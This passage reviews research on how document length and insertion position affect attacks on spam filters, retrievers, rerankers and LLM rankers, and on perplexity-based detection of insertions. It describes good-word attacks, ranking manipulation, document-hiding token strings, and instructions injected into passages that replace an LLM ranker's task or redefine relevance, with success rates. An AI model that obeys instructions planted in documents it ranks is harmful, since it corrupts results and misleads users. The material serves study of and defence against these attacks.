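Older spam filters add up evidence from every word. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked two such filters by adding "good words", which are words more common in legitimate email than in spam. One was a naive Bayes filter, which gives a message with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the score

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

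and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Words common in spam raise the score, and good words lower it. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them by a different method.

Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores zero or more, and each good word lowers the score by 0.5. A message that scores 6 needs 13 good words, because 12 would lower it to zero, which is still blocked. A message that scores 30 needs 61. A longer message needs more good words only if its extra text adds evidence of spam. The table starts with a 100-word message that scores 6 and adds 400 words of different kinds.

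| Message | Score | Good words needed | Inserted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 words | 6 | 13 | 11.5% |
| Plus 400 words equally typical of spam | 30 | 61 | 10.9% |
| Plus 400 neutral words | 6 | 13 | 2.5% |
| Plus 400 words that each lower the score by 0.01 | 2 | 5 | 1.0% |

In the second row, the attacker needs about the same share as before, as the simple classifier model behind the dilution argument predicts. That model assumes every host token supports the correct label. If the extra text is neutral instead, the same 13 words still work in a message five times as long, and if it slightly favors the wrong label, fewer words are enough.

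Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled, and measured how many good words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. They tried several ways of finding the words:

| How the attacker finds good words | Model calls | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare word frequencies in public texts and in spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
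| Test words on the filter and keep the first that work | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Test words on the filter and keep the strongest | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

The first row gives the best result for each filter, which came from news articles for naive Bayes and from online discussion posts for maximum entropy. An attacker who can't test the filter wouldn't know which source to choose. Words that are merely common in English worked much less well, and the attack needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them.

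To test words on the filter, the attacker first needs a message that the filter only just blocks. The attacker starts with a legitimate email, then removes its words and adds words from a spam email, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The attacker then adds each dictionary word to this message in turn. If the filter lets the message through, the word is good.

Unlike TextFooler, this search doesn't need more calls for a longer document, because the attacker can use the same list for every message. Lowd and Meek note that sending 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for a spammer who then gets 10 million messages through. The list is reusable because the filter gives each word a fixed weight. In a model like BERT, a word's effect depends on the text around it, so a list that works in one document may fail in the next.

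Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter, but it was easier to fool once the attacker could test words. Its strongest good word supplied 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. How heavily a classifier relies on individual words can therefore matter more to an attacker than the length of the host document.

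When Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words per message from the list of strongest words, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that this defence works only if spammers keep using the same words.

Neither team reported results by message length, so the table of 500-word messages shows predictions from the formula. The filters are about two decades old, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier that adds up fixed word weights.

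### Scoring passages separately

A search engine can also cut a document into passages, score each against the search, and use the highest score for the whole document:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \max_i \; s(q, p_i)$$

Here $q$ is the search, $p_i$ is the document's $i$-th passage and $s$ is the ranker's score. If the engine cuts a 2,000-word document into 100-word passages, 20 inserted words make up 1% of the document but 20% of the passage that contains them. On the shop's page, the owner's 15-word sentence would be 15% of its passage instead of 0.5% of the page. Adding paragraphs about sleep elsewhere on the page wouldn't lower that 15%, so splitting the document largely removes dilution.

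The sentence raises the page's score only if it makes one passage score higher than the page's current best. If the best passage scores 0.6 and the sentence lifts another from 0.3 to 0.5, the page's score stays at 0.6. The owner should therefore add the sentence to the passage that already matches the search best. The effect also depends on where the engine cuts the page into passages. If it cuts every 100 words without overlap, a 15-word sentence placed at random has a 14% chance of being split between two passages.

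The high success rates from experiments on MS MARCO passages are more relevant to this design than to one that averages over the page. But they may still overstate how often an attack would succeed here, because the engine also scores every rival page by its best passage. The owner's altered passage would have to beat the best of perhaps 30 passages on each rival page, which is harder than beating 30 ordinary ones.

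Averaging the passage scores brings dilution back. Suppose the sentence raises the score of the best of the page's 30 passages from 0.6 to 0.8. The highest score rises by 0.2, the average of the top three by 0.067, and the average of all 30 by only 0.007. The sum also rises by 0.2, however many passages there are, but it gives long pages an advantage even without an attack.

### When one bad segment is enough

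Cutting a document into pieces helps an attacker who wants to raise its highest score. It hurts one who wants to hide something, because the bad part no longer shares a score with the harmless text around it. Jorgensen and colleagues built a defence against good-word attacks on this principle, using a method called multiple-instance learning. The filter divides an email into segments and treats it as spam if any segment is spam. If $p_j$ is the probability that segment $j$ is spam, the probability for the whole email is

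$$P(\text{spam}) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

Suppose the half of an email with the sales pitch has a spam probability of 0.95, and the half with the good words has a spam probability of 0.02. The whole email still gets 0.951, and adding more good words to the second half can't lower that below 0.95.

Jorgensen and colleagues used 36,674 messages from a public collection to test several ways of dividing an email. The simplest cuts it in the middle. Another ignores word order and sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups. The researchers added up to 500 good words to half of the spam and measured recall at a fixed precision of 0.9, where nine in ten blocked messages were spam. The last column gives the estimated share of altered spam that each filter still caught, assuming it caught the unaltered spam at its original rate.

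| Filter | Recall before attack | Recall with 500 good words | Altered spam still caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the whole email | 0.986 | 0.567 | 15% |
| Cut in half, good words at the end | 0.972 | 0.673 | 37% |
| Cut in half, good words spread through the email | 0.972 | 0.506 | 4% |
| Words sorted by type | 0.963 | 0.927 | 89% |

Sorting by type worked best because the good words end up in the legitimate group wherever the spammer puts them. Discarding the neutral and legitimate words also made the filter immune to the attack, but its recall never rose above 0.757. When an attacker who knew the filter's training data and word list added every useful good word to every spam message, recall fell to 0.743 for the sorting filter and 0.057 for logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated in practice.

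The results for the filter that cuts emails in half suggest that length could help the defender. If the spammer appends good words to the end, the first half contains only the original message until the added words outnumber the original ones. An attacker would need to append more than 3,000 words to affect the first half of a document as long as the shop's page. Jorgensen and colleagues give a similar explanation for why this filter's recall fell sharply only after they added more than 50 words.

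Spreading the good words would also be harder in a long document. The spreading attack put three good words before and after every six words of the message, up to a limit of 500 good words. That covers at most about 1,000 words of the message, so it would leave the second half of a 3,000-word document untouched. Jorgensen and colleagues didn't compare short and long messages, so these are predictions.

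The same rule can cause false alarms on long documents. If every segment of a harmless document has a 2% probability of being spam, the formula gives the whole document a 4% probability when it has two segments and 45% when it has 30. A filter trained on emails cut in half would need retraining or a different threshold to handle long pages.

If a search company used both designs, they would affect the shop owner in opposite ways. A sentence promoting magnesium tablets would raise the page's position in a ranker that uses the highest-scoring passage, because the other 29 passages couldn't dilute it. For the same reason, the sentence would make the page more likely to be labeled "advertising" by a classifier that applies the label when any passage looks like an advertisement.

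### Attention across the whole document

Language models and long-input encoders can read the shop's page in one go. They use attention, in which each token takes in information from other tokens, weighted by how strongly it matches them. In a simplified case with one attention step, suppose all $m$ host tokens get the same matching score and each of the $k$ inserted tokens scores $\delta$ higher. The insertion's share of the attention is then

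$$A = \frac{k\,e^{\delta}}{k\,e^{\delta} + m}$$

For 20 inserted tokens, this gives:

| Extra matching score $\delta$ | 80 host tokens | 480 host tokens | 3,900 host tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 46% | 9% |
| 5 | 97% | 86% | 43% |

A longer host reduces the insertion's share, but a strong match can offset a large increase in length. The share stays the same if $\delta$ rises by 0.69 each time the host doubles in length, or by 3.9 when the host grows from 80 to 3,900 tokens. Real models have many layers and attention heads, and the host's tokens don't all score the same. For example, other sentences about magnesium on the shop's page would also draw some of the attention.

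A sentence that a page's owner inserts is more likely to match a query strongly in a reranker than in a dense retriever, because the tokens of a query such as "does magnesium help you sleep" can attend directly to that sentence. A dense retriever computes the page's vector before the search, so the query can't direct attention to the inserted sentence.

Full attention is expensive because every token is compared with every other. A text eight times as long needs 64 times as many comparisons. Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Big Bird*, say that common hardware at the time limited such models to roughly 512 tokens. Their model, BigBird, makes fewer comparisons. Each token attends to its neighbours within a fixed window, a few tokens chosen at random, and a few "global" tokens, which attend to the whole text and to which every other token attends. If $N(i)$ is the set of tokens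 that token $i$ attends to, the output for that token is

$$\text{ATTN}(X)_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma\!\left(Q_h(x_i)\,K_h(X_{N(i)})^{\top}\right) V_h(X_{N(i)})$$

The functions $Q_h$ and $K_h$ produce the matching scores for attention head $h$, $\sigma$ turns the scores into weights, and $V_h$ produces the information they combine. With full attention, $N(i)$ is the whole document. In BigBird, the size of $N(i)$ is fixed, so total computation grows in proportion to document length. This allowed inputs up to eight times as long as before, or about 4,096 tokens, just enough for the shop's page. Longformer, an earlier model, uses a sliding window and a few global tokens, but not BigBird's random tokens.

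In such a model, if the window is 400 tokens, 20 inserted tokens make up 5% of what a nearby token attends to, however long the document is. But a classifier usually takes its answer from a global token, which attends to all 3,900 host tokens. The shorter reach of ordinary tokens therefore shouldn't remove dilution, though it could let the insertion strongly alter the tokens around it first.

### Tests on models that read thousands of tokens

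Recent tests of long-input embedding models, which turn text into vectors for dense retrieval, show that the simple averaging account described earlier is incomplete. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into documents of up to 8,192 tokens, varied the order of the articles, and compared each document's vector with the vectors of its individual articles. They tested mGTE, which takes the document's vector from a special token at the start, and jina-v3, which averages the vectors of all the tokens.

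Both models represented the first article best. *Dwell in the Beginning* (2024), *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) and *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same preference. The order of the articles wouldn't affect a plain average of fixed token vectors. But in jina-v3, the token vectors of later articles had moved further from what they would be if the article stood alone, which fits the earlier point that attention changes the token vectors before a model averages them.

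Schuhmacher and colleagues partly attribute mGTE's preference for early text to the start token, which attends most to the opening. Their remedy divides the document into 128-token blocks and forces the start token to give each block equal attention. They designed this to make later text easier to find, but it would also limit the direct influence of a short insertion. The shop's page has 31 blocks, so a sentence inside one of them could receive at most about 3% of the start token's attention in the adjusted layers, however strongly it matched, though it could still have an indirect effect by changing other tokens. The researchers didn't test attacks, and their articles were 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, so their results show little about the effect of a single sentence.

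For language models, the closest evidence comes from tests that hide one fact in a long text. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat extracted a stated fact almost perfectly wherever it appeared, and their performance stayed stable as the text grew. Other models did significantly worse on longer texts. A tiny share of the text can therefore determine a model's answer, at least when the question asks for that fact. The owner's sentence might affect a ranker in the same way when the search is about magnesium. But a ranker also has to judge the whole page and compare it with others, which these tests didn't require.

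The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it warned against making things up, ChatGPT-5-mini often failed to use facts in the middle and later parts of the text once the text filled more than 60% of the model's capacity. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) likewise measures length relative to what the model can accept:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = \frac{L_{\text{input}}}{L_{\text{max}}}$$

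The shop's page would fill 48% of an 8,192-token limit but only 3% of a 128,000-token one. Researchers who report length only in words could therefore confuse the effect of the amount of text around the insertion with the effect of how close the input is to the model's limit.

The LongPIBench results show that a short injected instruction can still be harmful when the system reads the full document. *MINE* (2026) introduces a benchmark that better isolates the effect of length. It lengthens short question-answering texts that contain injected text, adding material before and after the part that holds the answer. The 694 long versions average 4,032 words, somewhat more than the shop's page. The benchmark tests each defence on both versions of the same 694 samples, so a difference in results can't come from the choice of questions. However, the task is question answering, and a defence that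 works there might not protect a ranker.

### Predictions for each design

The table gives the predicted effect of a longer host on one inserted sentence of fixed length. "Partly" means that an experiment described so far tested the mechanism but didn't vary the host's length on its own.

| Design | Predicted effect of a longer host | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, sentence at the start | Dilution stops at the input limit | No; follows from the formula |
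| Truncation, sentence past the limit | The sentence has no effect | Partly; Jorgensen and colleagues changed the limit on a spam filter |
| Summed evidence | Weaker only if the extra text supports the correct label | Partly; Lowd and Meek counted the words needed |
| Averaged token vectors | Weaker, roughly in line with the inserted share | Partly; Tamber and Lin varied the size of the insertion |
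| Highest-scoring passage, attacker wants a higher score | Little change if the sentence is in the best passage | Partly; many attacks on separate passages |
| Average of all passage scores | Weaker in proportion to the number of passages | No; follows from the formula |
| Any bad segment decides, attacker wants to hide it | Little change if the bad text stays in its own segment; harder if it is spread over many | Partly; Jorgensen and colleagues split emails into two or three parts |
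| Full attention | Weaker, but a strong match can offset much of the length | Partly; fact-finding tests and injected instructions |
| Window and global attention | Strong effect on nearby tokens, weaker effect on the final output | No; follows from the design |

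## Where the text is inserted and what the attacker wants

Inserting a sentence at the top of a page can help one attacker and hurt another, so a result about position is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's aim. A shop owner whose page ranks 60th wants to raise it. An owner whose page already ranks first might want to add text unrelated to the search, such as an advertisement, without losing that rank. A rival shop might want to push the page down, perhaps by posting a comment under it.

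### How the aim changes the effect of length

The averaging model of a dense retriever predicts very different results for the first two aims. Let $c$ be the page's similarity to the search before the attack and $f$ the inserted share. A sentence that matches the search perfectly raises the similarity by about $f(1-c^2)$, as before. Now suppose the attacker inserts a foreign sentence whose vector is at right angles to both the page and the search. The similarity becomes

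$$c\cdot\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{(1-f)^2+f^2}} \approx c\left(1-\frac{f^2}{2}\right)$$

The gain from a matching sentence is proportional to $f$, but the loss from a foreign one is proportional to $f^2$. For 20 inserted tokens and a page that starts at 0.6:

| Document length in tokens | Gain from a matching sentence | Loss from a foreign sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.018 |
| 500 | 0.026 | 0.0005 |
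| 3,920 (the shop's page) | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

Length therefore makes it harder to raise a page and much easier to hide something in one.

To push a page down, an attacker needs unusual strings of tokens, because adding ordinary text on another subject barely lowers the page's score. To mirror an attack that raises a page, the added text would need a vector pointing directly away from the search query's, and ordinary text doesn't have one. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared texts on 24 subjects using three retrievers, and the lowest similarity between texts on different subjects was −0.14, where −1 would mean opposite directions.

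The averaging model ignores position. Experiments on short passages show that position matters a great deal.

### Raising a passage and hiding text in one

In January 2025, Tamber and Lin tested attacks with the first two aims on the same 11 models (five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two relevance judges), all from 2024 or earlier. They took the search queries from the TREC-DL 2019 and 2020 web collections.

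To raise a passage's rank, they took five random passages for each query and inserted the query at the start, at the end, or between two random words in the middle. To hide text, they inserted a random sentence into a top-ranked passage, as described earlier. The table shows how often the altered passage reached the top five or, for GPT-4o, received a grade of at least 2 out of 3.

| Model | Query in a random passage: start | Middle | End | Foreign sentence in a relevant passage: start | Middle | End |
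|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoT5-base (reranker) | 26.6% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 57.3% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| MiniLM (reranker) | 36.9% | 21.2% | 15.1% | 62.5% | 84.1% | 92.6% |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | 8.5% | 17.9% | 12.6% | 74.4% | 85.4% | 97.3% |
| Arctic-base (retriever) | 4.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 56.1% | 77.7% | 83.9% |
| E5-unsup (retriever) | 18.4% | 3.3% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 96.1% |

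The reversal is clearest for MonoT5-base, where the start was the best place to insert the query and the worst place to insert the foreign sentence. Tamber and Lin's explanation, that a passage seems more relevant when its relevant content comes first, fits both results.

Inserting the foreign sentence at the end worked better than inserting it at the start against all nine retrievers and rerankers. The effect of position was less consistent for the query. RankT5-base was easiest to fool when the query was in the middle, and E5-unsup, a retriever trained without labelled examples, when it was at the end. The other four retrievers ranked the altered passage in the top five less than 5% of the time wherever the query was inserted, so their results show little about the effect of position.

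The host passage mattered more than where the query was inserted in it. When Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of a passage that MonoT5-large had ranked fifth, the passage rose to first place in 71.1% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random passage. With the retriever BGE-large, the figures were 54.6% and 0%. The shop's page falls between these cases because it is about sleep but ranks 60th. The owner could insert the query without arousing suspicion, because many web pages use a question as a heading.

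Even an irrelevant host text can weaken the effect of an insertion. Tamber and Lin also inserted the query at the start of scrambled passages made of randomly chosen words. MonoT5-large ranked 44.5% of these in its top five, compared with 25.6% of the random passages. They suggest that the query has more influence in scrambled passages because the surrounding words are neutral in meaning. This fits the earlier prediction that a host on one subject dilutes an insertion more than a host whose words point in many directions.

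### More inserted text and longer hosts

Repeating the insertion also helped one aim and hurt the other. Inserting the query three times instead of once raised MonoT5-base's top-five rate from 26.6% to 61.2%. Adding a second foreign sentence at the start of a relevant passage cut the rate from 57.3% to 34.8%. A second sentence lowered the top-five rate for all nine retrievers and rerankers.

The strict success rates reported earlier usually rose with the length of the generated passage, with several exceptions. The looser measure (the top five, or a grade of at least 2) was more regular. It rose for all 11 models between 50 and 100 words. Between 100 and 200 words it fell for three:

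- the retriever E5-sup, from 72.6% to 63.9%
- MonoT5-base, from 74.4% to 70.3%
- MiniLM, from 76.7% to 74.8%

Only E5-sup ended below its 50-word rate. The sentence was probably inserted at the start of the generated passages, because the test's comparison figures for ordinary passages are identical to those for insertion at the start. That is the least effective position against retrievers and rerankers, so an attacker who put the sentence at the end might do better at every length.

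GPT-4o behaved differently. It gave the top grade to 53.2% of relevant passages with a foreign sentence at the start, but only 30.6% with the sentence at the end. Adding a second foreign sentence raised the share graded at least 2 from 97.9% to 99.0%. Inserting the query into random passages almost never worked, but inserting it into passages that GPT-4o had already graded 2 raised 46.0% of them to a 3, although the grade fell in about 6% of cases. Tamber and Lin call this behaviour counterintuitive and don't explain it. Advice about position that holds for rerankers may therefore be wrong for a language model, though GPT-4o is now an old one.

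The position of the inserted text mattered more than its content. A relevance score doesn't measure whether a passage is fit to show, and when Tamber and Lin replaced the random sentences with hateful ones, MonoT5-base kept even more of the passages in its top five (68.0%, compared with 57.3%). Differences in sentence length might explain the increase.

They describe their work as the first empirical study of hiding foreign text in relevant passages. However, *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search* (2024) had already tested promotional text placed before or after a document or its most relevant part. For MonoT5 and ColBERT (a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token), promotions written to fit the document did better than fixed ones. Against these two models, the owner of a top-ranked page about sleep would therefore do better to advertise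 tablets in a sentence about sleep than in a fixed advertisement. For the retriever Contriever, position mattered more than fit.

All of these hosts are only a few lines long, while the shop's page is 3,000 words. Extending the results to long documents is an inference, and it depends on how the system processes them. If a reranker stops at 512 tokens, an advertisement at the bottom of the shop's page doesn't change the page's score. If the system uses the highest-scoring passage, an advertisement in any other passage doesn't lower the score either.

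### Position preferences in retrievers

Dense retrievers' preference for early text helps explain the advantage of inserting text at the start. Lee and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into documents, or removed text, and measured how far each document's vector moved. Changes at the start lowered the similarity between the old and new vectors by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. Inserting text at the start therefore helps an attacker who wants to raise or lower a document's rank, but hinders one who wants the insertion to go unnoticed.

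*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) isolates the effect of position by moving the same evidence sentence to different places in a document. Every retriever tested gave lower scores when the sentence came later. Dragon-RoBERTa and a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO had the most negative t-statistics, but these reflect how consistent the drop is as well as its size, so they don't necessarily indicate a large loss. *Dwell in the Beginning* found the same preference for early text in complete web documents, which are closer to the shop's page.

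The evidence on rerankers conflicts. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), another version of *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, reports that moving the relevant content later hurt dense retrievers and ColBERT-style models but had little effect on rerankers or keyword matching. But in Tamber and Lin's test, moving the inserted query from start to end cut MonoT5-base's top-five rate by six-sevenths. The results may differ because a reranker could score a real answer highly wherever it appears, but give little weight to a bare question at the end of an unrelated passage. If so, an owner who adds a useful sentence about magnesium can place it more freely than one who pastes in the query.

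The preference for the start can also change with the training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models with different designs on documents whose relevant evidence came at the beginning, the middle or the end. The models generally favoured whichever position their training data favoured. Training on an even mix reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%, and average retrieval performance was still competitive.

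The start of the document is the natural guess for where to insert text, but an attacker who doesn't know the training data can't be sure it is best. If a search company trains on an even mix, inserted text would be less effective at the top of a page but probably more effective further down. The attacker could also use a surrogate model to choose the position, as IDEM does by trying a sentence at every gap.

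### Injected instructions often work better at the end

An instruction to a language model doesn't need to make the document look relevant, so putting it at the start may not help. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, introduced the two kinds of injected instruction described earlier. In their main experiments, they put the instruction at the end of a passage. They then tried the start and concluded that the weakness is "position-agnostic".

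That conclusion rests on a small test by Qian and colleagues. It covered only the instruction that redefines relevance, on four models, with two documents or a list in the prompt, and didn't include setwise ranking. In seven of the eight comparisons, the success rates for insertion at the start and at the end were within six percentage points of each other. The large exception was Qwen3-32B choosing between two documents, where the rate was 95.1% at the end and 58.8% at the start.

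Yin and colleagues repeated the work in 2026 and found almost the same gap for that model, 95.4% against 57.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most other pairwise results differed little by position. In many setwise tests, however, the inserted instruction worked better at the end, by about 10 to 20 points. This difference was clearest for Qwen3 models when the instruction redefined relevance, and for Gemma-3 models when it replaced the task.

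The next table gives results for four models in setwise tests. As before, the success rates come from attacks on a single document, and the nDCG@10 figures come from attacks on every irrelevant candidate.

| Model | Instruction | Success, start | Success, end | nDCG@10, start | nDCG@10, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Replace the task | 55.6% | 73.0% | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Redefine relevance | 47.8% | 70.6% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
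| Gemma-3-4B | Replace the task | 27.0% | 56.0% | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Redefine relevance | 31.8% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | Replace the task | 85.8% | 90.0% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | Redefine relevance | 99.3% | 96.3% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Replace the task | 96.9% | 94.1% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Redefine relevance | 95.6% | 83.9% | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in ranking quality. Its nDCG@10 was 0.69 without an attack, 0.52 with the task-replacing instruction at the start, and 0.16 with the instruction at the end.

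Yin and colleagues report that placing the instruction at the end did more damage for 14 of 15 models, with a mean difference in nDCG@10 of 0.11. Their published scores give that mean only for the 14 models, and including the exception, Qwen3-30B-A3B, lowers it to 0.10. The difference was under 0.03 for three of the 14: two Flan-T5 models, which the attack hardly affected, and Gemma-3-1B, which ranked badly even without an attack. Position mattered about twice as much when the instruction replaced the task (a mean difference of 0.13 across all 15 models) as when it redefined relevance (0.07).

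Part of the explanation may be what Yin and colleagues call recency bias. Most current language models process text in one direction, and they may give more weight to instructions near the end of the prompt. Flan-T5's encoder processes text in both directions, and attacks on it succeeded only about 3% of the time on average. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction. Recency bias also can't explain the whole gap, because only the last document ends where the candidate text ends.

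The start and end of these passages were only about 50 words apart, as in Tamber and Lin's tests. The difference in effect between inserting an instruction at the start and at the end might grow on a 3,000-word page. It might also disappear if a long document is in the middle of the prompt and the model gives little weight to either end of the document. Truncation could reverse the difference by removing an instruction at the end.

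Qian and colleagues also ran a small test on complete web pages. They took ten popular searches, collected Google's top ten results for each, and had two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, rank the pages by comparing them in pairs. They added an instruction to the end of the page each model had ranked last. Out of a possible nine places, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 2.3 with Llama-3-70B, depending on the wording of the ranking prompt.

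These gains look small compared with the success rates of nearly 100% for the related Llama-3.3-70B on passages. The difference could be due to dilution, the different model, or the loss of text past the model's input limit. Qian and colleagues don't report page lengths and didn't try inserting text at the start of the page, so their test can't separate these causes.

### Pushing a document down

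In *Someone Hid It!*, Li and colleagues assume an attacker with less access than almost any other in this literature. The attacker can read a document and add a few tokens to it, as a Wikipedia editor or forum user could, but knows nothing about the retriever, the other documents or the searches people will make, and does not query the target model. The attacker wants to keep the document out of the results for any search on its subject.

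The attack works on a surrogate, a Qwen1.5 language model with 4 billion parameters:

1. A language model reads the document and writes several searches that it might answer.
2. A gradient search, similar to HotFlip, changes the inserted tokens to make the document less similar to the closest of these searches.
3. The same method changes the words of the searches to make them more similar to the altered document.
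4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, so that the inserted tokens have to work against increasingly difficult searches.

The attacker adds the resulting string of ten unrelated tokens to the end of the document. Li and colleagues measured similarity using the surrogate's initial word vectors instead of its final output, because tokens chosen this way generally transferred better to other models.

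They attacked every relevant document in four collections (economics, psychology, biology and robotics), each with 50,000 to 62,000 documents. The table gives the average share of relevant documents that each retriever placed in its top 50.

| Retriever | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| Jina-v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| SFR-Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 40.5% |
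| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| Granite-R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The attack lowered every average, which is notable because its ten tokens were written without access to the target. But "globally effective", as Li and colleagues call it, is too strong a description. The largest fall was on a bigger model from the surrogate's own family, but that model still kept about 85% of its original recall, and the attack had almost no effect on the newest Qwen retriever.

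For comparison, they asked a language model to write text that would lower a document's rank for a known search. This had the opposite effect, raising recall in the top 50 on Qwen1.5-7B from 44.2% to 49.4%, probably because the text was about the search's subject. A rival who posted an ordinary comment about magnesium under the shop's page might likewise help the shop.

Li and colleagues also reversed their method to raise the rankings of randomly chosen documents. Recall in the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%, so the reversed method does little to promote irrelevant pages.

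Changing the number of inserted tokens made little difference. Under simple averaging, a larger share of inserted tokens would have a larger effect, so probably either some other mechanism is at work or the first few tokens produce most of the effect the method can achieve. Position mattered on EmbeddingGemma, the only retriever on which it was tested. The attack was weakest in the middle of the document and much stronger at the start and the end.

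The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of document length. The four collections have average document lengths of 84 to 121, but Li and colleagues don't state the unit. If it is tokens, ten added tokens would make up roughly 8% to 11% of an average document, compared with 0.3% of the shop's page. One of their printed examples has over 7,000 characters, so the attack was run on some long documents, but they don't report results by length.

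The attack is also slower on long documents. It took 23 seconds per document on average, and its running time includes a term that grows with the square of the document's length. If that term dominates and the average length is about 120 tokens, the attack would take about six hours on the shop's page.

A rival who can only comment under the page also has to place the tokens after all 3,000 words, where truncation could remove them. If the retriever stores a separate vector for each passage, the tokens would affect only the last one, and the page could still be retrieved through any other passage. An editor who could change the opening would have a better chance, but would have to put a string of unrelated tokens where every reader starts.

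## Detecting a short insertion in a long document

A string of unrelated tokens, like the one that Li and colleagues add to hide a document, looks odd to a human reader. But a search engine has millions of pages, too many for people to read, so it needs an automatic filter. Document length causes problems for filters as well as for attackers. When a filter computes one score for the whole text, the surrounding text dilutes the evidence of an insertion, but checking the text piece by piece creates more chances to flag a page with no insertion.

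### One score for the whole text

The most common filters use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A token's surprisal is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 3% has a surprisal of about 3.5 nats, and one with a probability of 0.012% has about 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A text that averages 3.5 nats per token has a perplexity of about 33, the same as if the model had to choose among 33 equally likely tokens at each position.

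Suppose an attacker inserts 20 tokens of gibberish at 9 nats each into ordinary text that averages 3.5 nats per token. If the result is 100 tokens long, the average surprisal is $(80 \times 3.5 + 20 \times 9)/100 = 4.6$ nats and the perplexity is about 99, three times that of the original text. If the result is 2,000 tokens long, the average is 3.555 nats and the perplexity is 35. A filter that flags perplexity above 50 would catch the first text but miss the second.

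For an inserted share $f$, the perplexity of the whole text is a weighted geometric mean of its two parts:

$$\text{PPL} = \text{PPL}_{\text{host}}^{\,1-f} \times \text{PPL}_{\text{inserted}}^{\,f}$$

This assumes that the insertion doesn't change the surprisal of the host's tokens, which is roughly true except for the few tokens right after the inserted text. The inserted text in the example has a perplexity of about 8,100 on its own, but its weight on the shop's page is only 0.5%.

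The fall in perplexity slightly overstates the problem, because clean documents also differ less from one another as they get longer. Random variation between tokens averages out in a long text, so a small rise in its perplexity is more unusual than the same rise in a short one. If surprisal varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ nats and the tokens vary independently, $k$ inserted tokens that are each $\Delta$ nats above normal raise the average by

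$$z = \frac{k\,\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}$$

standard deviations. The signal therefore weakens with the square root of the length. The table uses the same 20 tokens and assumes $\sigma = 3$. The last column gives the share of attacked documents that a filter would catch if it flagged 1% of clean documents of the same length, assuming that the averages follow a normal distribution.

| Document length in tokens | Perplexity after insertion | Rise in standard deviations | Attacked documents caught |
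|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 500 | 41 | 1.6 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 35 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 3,920 (the shop's page) | 34 | 0.6 | 4% |

A real filter would probably do worse on the longer documents. A medical page is harder to predict throughout than a recipe, so the difference between them doesn't average out with length.

All of this concerns gibberish insertions. The owner's sentence about magnesium is ordinary English, at perhaps 3.5 nats per token, so it wouldn't raise a document's perplexity, whatever the document's length.

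### Short windows and false alarms

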